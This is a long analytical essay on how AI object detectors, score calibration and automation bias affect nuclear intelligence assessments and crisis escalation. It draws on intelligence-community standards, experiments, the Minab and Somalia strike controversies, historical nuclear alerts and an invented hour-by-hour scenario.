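The word "probably" appears throughout, but the claim expands from one vehicle to a whole missile force. If the imagery analyst was 70 per cent sure that the vehicle was a launcher, and half of all launchers seen on that road are dispersing rather than training, the chance of a dispersal is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent, which is too low to justify the "probably" in the last line without other evidence.

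The lower threshold matters even though this vehicle scored well above it. An all-source analyst who receives twice the usual number of launcher reports, and doesn't know that somebody lowered the threshold, will naturally attribute the increase to activity on the ground. Reporting how many boxes the imagery analyst rejected that morning would also help, since many rejections suggest that the detector is performing poorly. Without a note on cloud, nobody further up can tell whether there were no other launchers or whether cloud hid the places where they might have been.

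Some shortening is unavoidable because nobody could brief a president on a thousand scores. Shortening does more harm when the all-source analyst cannot recover the omitted details.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90 per cent probability

To test whether a detector is calibrated, engineers can collect, say, 1,000 detections with scores close to 0.9 and check what each object was. If about 900 were launchers, the detector is calibrated at that score. If only 600 were, it is overconfident. An overconfident detector may still be useful if it ranks launchers above trucks quite reliably, and engineers can correct its scores by converting a raw 0.9 to 0.6.

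The correction works only on images like those in the test. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on a collection in which half the vehicles are launchers. There, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and because launchers and other vehicles are equally common, all of that comes from the image. The score is worth a likelihood ratio of 9. On real roads, perhaps one long vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher. The odds are then

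9 × (1/999) ≈ 0.009,

which is a probability of about 0.9 per cent. The software still displays 0.9. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that launchers and trucks look the same to the detector in both places, and vehicle detectors have done much worse in unfamiliar regions.

An agency could recalibrate the model's scores for each region and season if it had enough confirmed launchers from each. It would still have to choose a base rate, and the base rate depends on whether the adversary is dispersing its launchers, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. A vehicle with a given score is more likely to be a launcher on a day when twenty are out than on a day when all are in garages, so no single conversion from score to probability is correct for every day.

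### How American analysts express probability and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for written judgements in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. The directive grew out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate used the language of confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

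The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for seven bands of likelihood and strongly discourages mixing the sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
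| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the basis for a judgement, including how many sources there are, how good they are and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst might judge an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because cloud has hidden the bases from view for a week. To stop readers confusing the two, ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

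A detector's score can be read as a likelihood only if somebody has calibrated it for the place and the day. It isn't a confidence level in ICD 203's sense either, because it doesn't reflect how many other sources exist or how old they are. But engineers usually call it a "confidence score", so a reader used to intelligence reports could easily take "confidence 0.9" to mean "high confidence", which is a claim about the whole body of evidence.

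The scale is also too coarse for rare events. Its lowest band starts at 1 per cent, so it has no term for an alarm with a one in 3,000 chance of being real. An analyst would presumably call the chance "remote", and a reader who looked up that term's range would overestimate the chance at least thirtyfold.

Still, an analyst who followed ICD 203 closely would keep much of what was lost in the forest-road example. The directive calls for analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, including their age, completeness and possible deception, and to distinguish evidence from assumptions. Analysts are also expected to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have a high impact, so "tanker truck" and "exercise" should both have stayed in the assessment.

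*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, warns that AI tools used to draft assessments may push analysts towards the most common interpretation and away from dissent. The article argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

### A label for products that no person has handled

NGA now sends out some products that software has made from start to finish, without an imagery analyst. It puts a standard border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know that a product was machine-generated so that they could ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely.

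The label includes a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product, so readers can distinguish a report that an analyst wrote and a program sent out from one that no analyst has read. Software fills in the matrix automatically.

NGA would not release the template or its full wording. Judging from the public description, a reader of the assessment learns which steps a machine carried out, but apparently not the score, the threshold, the quality of the image or how often the model is wrong in that kind of terrain. The president would know to question the finding but would have little information to base the question on.

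It is unclear how widely NGA uses the label for warning. Whitworth listed warning, along with targeting and safe navigation, among the situations in which a human may need to double-check the model. If the agency follows that principle, fully automatic reports of dispersing launchers should be rare. The more common problem may be that a report loses its label as several people pass it along.

A second directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505), addresses this. It followed a White House memorandum of October 2024 and ordered agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when artificial intelligence had "produced or substantially influenced" data, with exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources. It also called for a central register of models, regular audits, and data that people could trace from input to output as far as practicable. The phrase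 "substantially influenced" is open to interpretation. If an analyst looked at a forest road only because software had flagged it, and then identified a launcher by eye, the software arguably influenced the report a great deal, but the analyst might honestly regard the finding as their own.

NGA's other safeguard is its scheme for Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). The scheme has formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which summarises what a model is for and how it performed in tests. MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology, reported that the criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency.

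An all-source analyst could learn from a good model card that a detector was not trained on images of snow. The card describes average performance in past tests, and the label describes who or what made a particular product, but neither estimates how likely it is that a particular vehicle in an image is a launcher. The published accounts of the scheme do not mention calibration.

### One detection counted as two sources

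Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the objects his agency looks for typically fill about 0.02 per cent of the field of view, and that he always wanted several overlapping sources before calling an identification positive. In the same interview he said that models combining several kinds of data would help the agency decide where to look next. These aims can conflict, because if a detection determines where the second sensor looks and what the second analyst expects to see, the second source is no longer fully independent of the first.

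In the earlier odds calculation, three indicators shared an error because one image set them all off. A second look, by contrast, produces new data. Suppose a detection has left a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher. The agency orders a new image and gives it to an analyst who knows nothing about the first. The analyst says "launcher" for 90 per cent of real launchers and 10 per cent of other vehicles, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the analyst says "launcher" this time, the probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

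Now suppose somebody tells the analyst that software has found a launcher there and asks for confirmation. The analyst now accepts unclear shapes more readily, saying "launcher" for 95 per cent of real launchers and 40 per cent of other vehicles. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.4, and a yes raises the probability to only 21 per cent. An all-source analyst who doesn't know about the request will treat the yes as an independent identification and write "roughly even chance" where the correct term is "unlikely".

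Repeated looks can have the same effect even if every analyst works blind. If five analysts each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a truck for a launcher, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

If the file includes one positive result but omits four negative ones, a second source will seem to confirm that a truck is a launcher. The sources' errors may also not be independent, since a tanker truck that looks like a launcher in a photograph may also look like one on radar.

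A second look is still the best way to expose a false detection, but people can misjudge how much evidence it adds. There is some evidence that trained professionals make this mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists treated a program's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight. Access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but access to patient information that the program lacked did.

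When doctor and program agree, the radiologists' two mistakes have opposite effects. Ignoring the overlap makes the combined evidence look too strong, and giving the program too little weight makes it look too weak. Launcher analysts may not make both mistakes, or may not make them to the same degree.

### Experiments on too much trust and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, who had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then recommended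 an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was human, whether it had finished its testing and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Among extensively tested advisers, they followed humans most readily, but they preferred the algorithm when testing was still under way. The estimated chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge of artificial intelligence, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

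Switching answers after receiving advice is not always a mistake, since advice is partly meant to correct wrong answers. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to anyone who offered help. An imagery analyst with ten years' experience would have less reason to do so.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. In only those trials where the algorithm was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18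 per cent after adjustment for other differences.

The study also reports that participants often trusted the algorithm too little, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably much too high. The cadets' 516 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which they would have received an algorithm's advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with them. The advice was correct in about half of those trials, or 258, and the cadets kept their answer in 229 of these. Given how well they did in practice, most of those 229 answers were probably already right, so the cadets had no reason to change them. Kahn and colleagues concede that they could not separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

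Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while the public hardly responded to this difference. Trained readers may therefore pay attention to an accreditation on a model card. But the well-tested adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other, so accreditation can also make people more willing to follow a bad recommendation.

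Israeli soldiers trusted machines less than they trusted people. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially if many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars often assume it without data.

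That complaint is fair, but the comparison is between two kinds of adviser, so it doesn't show whether participants accepted too many bad targets from both. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that people had become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. People may also behave differently in a war. Press reports said Israeli officers approved suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

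Too little trust in a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Australian Army Research Centre found that in simulations of decisions about lethal force, users may ignore a system's data entirely.

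Much of the stronger evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

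Experiments with intelligence analysis are still small. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants 50 news articles and half an hour to assess a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Those with a tool that searched and summarised the texts produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources than the other participants. However, the tool always linked to the full article, so users could check its output against the source, which is not possible when a model draws a box on a hazy image.

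In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 working analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or computer-generated, and training made them better at telling the two apart. But spotting a fake picture is a different skill from doubting a detector's reading of a genuine one. None of these experiments gave imagery analysts a false launcher detection and measured how often they passed it on.

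They also tested mainly one kind of error, following bad advice. No one at West Point could miss an aircraft because the software had not flagged it, but an analyst who searches only where a detector has drawn boxes can make that mistake every day. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people over-relied on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its quality varied. An analyst who rejects 98 of every 100 boxes will stay suspicious and may throw out a real launcher. If better software makes 98 of every 100 boxes correct, the two wrong ones will be harder to catch.

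### The Minab school strike and Maven in Somalia

The strike on the elementary school in Minab happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran. Agahi puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and cites the strike as an example of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence.

The software's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on artificial intelligence, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, whose Maven system the US military used to select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran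 Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Minab is therefore poor evidence about detectors but better evidence about outdated information, which the press accounts describe more specifically. Better image recognition does not correct an outdated record. A similar error could affect a nuclear assessment. If a missile unit moved to a new base and the database still listed the old one, software could correctly report empty garages, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the launchers had dispersed. ICD 203 lists the age of information among the things analysts should describe, but someone must first notice that the record is old.

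In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

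Most of that increase comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. With so few strikes in the first period, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

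Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. The counts do not support that claim, but comparing them before and after Maven cannot show that it caused the deaths. Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

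Early versions of the software were weak. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Airwars drew on, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. But Shabibi's most detailed case, from Syria in 2019, began with a correct detection. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

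## How an assessment leads to a raised alert or a changed crisis

Leaders who read that an adversary "is probably dispersing its missiles" can respond in many ways, most of them well short of using a weapon. Acton (2020) points out in *Is It a Nuke?* that they also have time for steps they could not take if a missile were already in flight.

### What leaders can do before a launch

The table gives rough values, which vary from country to country.

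| Step | How visible | How fast | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reconnaissance | Low for satellites, high for aircraft near the border | Hours | Easily |
| Higher readiness, such as recalling crews and arming bombers | Partly visible, and likely to leak | Minutes to order, hours or days to complete | Within days |
| Dispersing bombers to other airfields | High | Hours | Within a day or two |
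| Sending more submarines to sea | High in port, very low afterwards | A day or more | Slowly, since they have to sail home |
| A private message to the adversary | Only the recipient sees it | Minutes to hours | A second message can correct it |
| A public accusation | Everyone sees it | Minutes | With difficulty |
| A strike on the launchers | Unmistakable | Hours | Not at all |

More reconnaissance is usually the safest step, but its risk depends on the method. An extra satellite pass carries no risk comparable to that of a drone flight, which can lead to a shootdown and retaliation. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone that it said had entered its airspace. Hersman and colleagues note that the United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites in response, and that the president called them off at the last minute.

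Higher readiness and dispersal are harder for an adversary to interpret. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, lists three reasons why a state changes its nuclear posture: to prepare for a launch, to show how serious a situation is, or to protect its forces from an attack it fears. A leader who disperses bombers as a warning needs the adversary to notice, but would rather the adversary ignored the move if its only purpose is to protect them.

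A government that moves nuclear weapons or raises their readiness as a signal cannot rely on getting the reaction it wants. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, according to Acton, the Soviet Union put nuclear-armed missiles in East Germany as a signal, and President Eisenhower probably never knew. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of US nuclear forces to put pressure on Moscow over Vietnam. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) quotes a CIA memorandum reporting no sign of acute Soviet concern. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had not been told the operation's purpose and suggested that someone explain it to him and his senior commanders.

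Governments can make public accusations quickly but find them hard to withdraw. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. Iraq had no such laboratories, but the United States had already invaded by the time inspectors established this.

### The American alert of October 1973

In each of the crises of 1973, 1990 and 1999, leaders received reports of nuclear preparations that other people later disputed. Machine learning played no part in these crises.

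On the evening of 24 October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned President Nixon that Moscow might act militarily in the Middle East on its own. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* reports that Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, later said he tried to reach Nixon at 9:50 p.m. and learned that the president had gone to bed. The National Security Archive attributes the order for DEFCON 3, early the next morning, to Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger. The Nixon Foundation (2014) attributes it to Nixon, who wrote in his memoirs that the situation called for action, "even the shock of a military alert". On either account the alert was meant as a signal, and news of it soon reached the press.

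Washington also had a report that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. Acton and Blanchette (2019), in *The United States’ Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled*, describe the alert as partly a response to this report, which they consider almost certainly wrong. They trace the report to an unreliable detector that seemed to pick up radiation from a Soviet freighter.

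Five days after the alert, CIA analysts reviewed the evidence in a memorandum, *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?* (1973). The suspect ship, the *Mezhdurechensk*, had passed through the Turkish straits on 22 October and reached Alexandria by the 25th. It had no record of carrying nuclear weapons, and it had sailed without a naval escort into a war zone where other Soviet ships had already sunk. Moscow could have flown warheads in more quickly and safely, and it denied even its Warsaw Pact allies access to such weapons.

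On the other hand, the analysts had confirmed a Scud missile launcher near some caves south of Cairo and two supply vehicles at the city's airport. With a conventional warhead, the Scud was too inaccurate to be much use against military targets, which made a nuclear purpose more plausible. But Egypt could use conventional Scuds to terrorise cities. The analysts concluded that the evidence did not yet make a strong case for nuclear weapons.

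The launcher was real, but it was unclear what it would fire. Getler's *Missiles Believed Sent to Egypt*, in the *Washington Post*, reported that Scuds had almost certainly arrived but that there was no evidence of nuclear warheads. That December, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government had no confirmation of the warhead reports either (Hansard, 1973). In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes a modern scenario in which China sends out conventionally armed DF-26 missiles during a war and US intelligence mistakes them for the nuclear version, an error that even a perfect launcher detector would not prevent.

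Israel's reaction during the 1973 war is the closest historical parallel to a misread launcher. According to Bergman's *The Nuclear Secrets of the Yom Kippur War*, American analysts identified vehicles in aerial and satellite images as the kind used for nuclear-armed Scuds. An Israeli adviser recalled the Americans saying this was essentially a nuclear unit, and the Israeli chief of staff responded by ordering the deployment of Jericho missiles. INSS's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* denies that Israel put nuclear warheads on its Jerichos or used its arsenal to send signals. *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) concludes that Israel probably took some precautionary steps during the war, which the United States noticed without reacting much.

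The freighter's contribution to the American alert is hard to judge. Israel National News reports that the historian Tim Naftali, drawing on declassified briefings, considers it central, along with two Soviet amphibious ships approaching Egypt. But Brezhnev's message would probably have produced a strong response without the freighter. The message and the freighter may have reinforced each other, since a threat to intervene is more alarming if warheads seem to be on the way, and a doubtful radiation reading is easier to believe after a threat.

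The threat may have been less deliberate than it looked. Russia Matters summarises an argument by the historian Sergey Radchenko that Soviet behaviour in the war was simply bad crisis management. The Soviet Union would also have struggled to carry out the threat quickly. Its airborne forces were apparently on advanced alert, but a CIA memorandum (1973) estimated that moving one of the seven divisions to the Middle East would take at least 350 flights, or substantially fewer if its equipment had gone by sea. Washington could have waited for signs of an airlift, but an alert meant to prevent one would then have come late.

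### India and Pakistan in 1990 and 1999

In the spring of 1990, India and Pakistan had large forces near their border while an uprising spread in Indian-controlled Kashmir. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. Gates reportedly told Pakistan's leaders that their country had no way to win in American war games. He urged India to hold back and proposed measures to build confidence between the two armies. Tension eased over the following weeks.

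The nuclear side of the story became widely known in March 1993, when the journalist Seymour Hersh published an account in *The New Yorker*. He wrote that US intelligence had seen signs of an evacuation at Kahuta, Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, and a truck convoy travelling from a suspected nuclear storage site to an air base. He also reported that F-16s were standing ready to deliver nuclear weapons. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Hersh it was the most dangerous nuclear situation of his time in government.

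Many of the people involved disputed Hersh's account. Robert Oakley and William Clark, the US ambassadors to Pakistan and India in 1990, later said they had known of no credible evidence that Pakistan had deployed nuclear weapons. They were speaking at a meeting for former officials held by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. American military attachés had toured the border areas during the crisis and found no preparations for an imminent war. The political scientist Devin Hagerty compared the competing accounts and found little support for Hersh's most dramatic claims.

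Sending an envoy was a suitable American response to weak evidence, whoever was right about the convoy. If a report is false, the people it concerns can deny it to the envoy, and the visit may help to prevent a conventional war even if no one has moved a bomb. Several of the officials said that a conventional war was their main worry anyway.

In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. President Clinton met Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in Washington on 4 July. Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took notes, wrote in 2002 that US intelligence had found disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible deployment. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his army was getting nuclear-armed missiles ready. By Riedel's account, Sharif looked surprised, said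 that India was probably doing the same, and later denied ordering it. He agreed that day to withdraw the troops.

Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, dismissed the claim in his 2006 memoir, writing that the country's nuclear capability was not yet operational. V. P. Malik, his Indian counterpart, recalled in his book that India had received reports of activity at a Pakistani missile range and had moved some of its missiles as a precaution. A disputed report about missile preparations thus seems to have led a nuclear-armed state to disperse its own missiles. India did so quietly, and there is no sign that the move made the crisis worse.

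Without the American evidence, outsiders can't tell whether Pakistan was preparing to fire missiles, moving them out of reach of Indian aircraft, or doing neither. People who help end a crisis also have some reason to describe it as nuclear. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, President Trump said the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. According to Perkovich, Indian and Pakistani analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

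### What makes leaders act on a false report

Leaders are more likely to believe a report that fits what they already suspect or resembles a warning they recently missed. The 1973 alert came less than three weeks after Egypt and Syria's attack surprised Israel and the United States. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes an official review which found that the analysts' conclusions before the attack were "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". After a failure like that, few officials would want to be the one who played down the next warning.

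The order in which reports arrive also matters. Hersman and colleagues describe anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. If leaders hear at nine o'clock that launchers are dispersing, a correction at noon may not fully undo the impression. They also describe a "technology effect", the tendency to associate technology, especially unfamiliar technology, with success. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that such mental shortcuts are particularly troublesome in a crisis, when information is incomplete and the stakes are high.

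Short missile flight times give leaders a reason to decide earlier. A missile fired between India and Pakistan could arrive in less than ten minutes, compared with about half an hour between Russia and the United States. Leaders who doubt they could decide in ten minutes have a stronger reason to act on strategic warning, when the evidence is weaker.

The pressure also depends on how much of its arsenal a country could lose. A government with submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after losing every bomber on the ground. One that keeps all its weapons at a few known bases might lose them all, so it may disperse them in response to a report that a better-protected country would ignore.

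Missing a real attack would usually be far worse than reacting to a false report. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, US intelligence had detected no nuclear warheads on the island, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that if the Soviet missiles had them, "you must assume" that the aircraft did too. President Kennedy doubted this for the MiG-21 fighters, asking why the Soviets would let a nuclear war begin in such a half-hearted way. According to Acton, Kennedy was right about the fighters, but the missiles and Il-28 bombers did have nuclear warheads.

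Underestimating the threat could also have been disastrous in the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had sent about 80 cruise missiles with nuclear warheads to Cuba to defend the coast. The CIA judged them to be conventional, and the US military drew up its invasion plans on that basis.

### When a small probability justifies a precaution

This reasoning can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming, B the loss that a precaution would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the precaution if it isn't. The precaution is worth taking if

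pB > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (B + c).

Suppose dispersing bombers before an attack would prevent a loss 1,000 times as great as the harm done by dispersing them needlessly. The leader should then disperse them whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A false report could therefore trigger dispersal by raising the leader's estimate slightly, from just below that threshold to just above it, even if the leader still thinks war is unlikely.

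The inequality leaves out the possibility that the precaution itself starts a war, for instance because the adversary takes the dispersal for preparations to attack. Let W be the loss in a nuclear war, s the share of it that the precaution would prevent, and q the probability that the precaution causes a war that would not otherwise have happened. The condition becomes

psW > (1 − p)(c + qW).

Fuel and overtime are trivial next to the cost of a nuclear war, so c hardly matters. W then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves approximately

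ps > (1 − p)q.

The harm from a nuclear war cancels out of the comparison, so its enormous size alone cannot justify a precaution. If the probability of an attack is 1 per cent and dispersal would prevent half the loss, dispersal is worthwhile only if its chance of causing a war is below about 0.5 per cent. For the garrison alarm with a one in 3,000 chance of being real, the limit is about one in 6,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of provoking a nuclear-armed adversary that precisely.

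In the same formula, the probability of attack needed to justify a response depends heavily on what the response is. Requesting another satellite image has a q of practically zero, so even a very weak report justifies it. A strike on the launchers would make war almost certain. With q equal to 1 and s still at one half, the probability of an attack would have to exceed two thirds to justify the strike.

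A precaution can also pass this test and still be dangerous as a habit. If leaders disperse their bombers every time a report has a 1 per cent chance of being right, they will do so about 99 times for nothing for each real attack. If each needless dispersal had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance that at least one of the 99 did so would be

1 − 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 9 per cent.

### An illustrative error, hour by hour

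The following scenario is invented. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in the fourth day of a border crisis. Snow fell overnight on one of B's missile garrisons.

At **06:10**, one of A's satellites photographs the garrison and the roads around it. Eight timber trucks are waiting on a forest road for a snowplough, and A's detector marks them all as mobile launchers. Its engineers could have prevented this by training it to recognise timber trucks as a separate class, as Pritt did with ground graders.

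**06:30.** The monitoring software adds the eight to the two launchers that are usually out, and the total of ten is above the alarm threshold of six. The snow in front of the garage doors has no tyre tracks, which would expose the error, but the software counts only vehicles.

At 07:15, an imagery analyst with forty detections to review sees long vehicles under snow near a missile base and reports "probable mobile launchers". The agency normally has a second analyst examine such images without seeing the first result, but it has suspended the practice to save time during the crisis.

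At 09:00, all-source analysts find two supporting signs. Military radio traffic near the garrison has increased, and the local army command has cancelled leave. Both reports are true, but the snow explains them, because B's army is helping to clear the roads. The analysts would probably have noticed this if somebody had asked them for one harmless cause of all three signs. They assess that B has likely begun to disperse its missiles.

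**10:00.** A's leaders meet. One asks how many sources support the assessment and is told three. It would be more useful to ask what each source shows by itself, because only the image suggests that any launcher has moved. The leaders could wait for the next satellite with a good view, which passes at 13:20, or call B's capital on the hotline. But most of A's bombers are at two airfields, and an adviser warns that they could be lost in minutes, so the leaders order the bombers to disperse.

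**At 11:30,** the first bombers take off. Most would have stayed at their home bases if the order had been to move them in stages and pause for the new image.

At 13:20, the road is clear and the trucks are at a sawmill. A can recall its bombers, but B's satellites may already have seen them leave.

A did not have to decide at ten o'clock. Suppose its leaders put the chance of an attack in the next 48 hours at 5 per cent, equally likely at any moment. The chance of an attack before the new image would then be about 0.35 per cent. If dispersal would prevent half the loss, moving the bombers at once instead of waiting would make sense only if the chance of the move causing a war was less than about 0.17 per cent. If the only choice were between dispersing at ten and never dispersing, the limit would be about 2.6 per cent. The option of waiting three hours therefore makes the acceptable risk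 of immediate dispersal about fifteen times smaller.

Together, the checks before take-off would catch more errors than any one of them alone. If there were five, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an error, about 3 per cent of errors would get through. If haste reduced each check's chance to 30 per cent, about 17 per cent would. In a real crisis the checks would probably all weaken at once, because the same fear and shortage of time affect everyone in the chain.

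### Whether AI analysis widens or narrows the room for restraint

The political scientists Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders in a meeting like the one at ten o'clock. They summarise their case in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs edited by Erskine. They want leaders to exercise "security dilemma sensibility", which means staying open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear and that their own actions helped to cause that fear. Software could search records of past crises and current data for patterns that human analysts overlook. It might, for example, show that B had dispersed its missiles whenever A held exercises nearby. Wheeler and Holmes also warn against relying too much on AI, because trust between leaders often depends on meeting face to face.

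RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI's main effect will be to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that AI in intelligence and early warning could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide.

James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, expects the opposite in many crises. His article *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) is about leaders using generative AI, which writes text and produces simulations, to imagine an adversary's next move. He argues that leaders can mistake a polished simulation for a prediction. If they repeatedly see the same unlikely path to war, they may start to plan around it, and the adversary may react to those plans in ways that seem to justify them.

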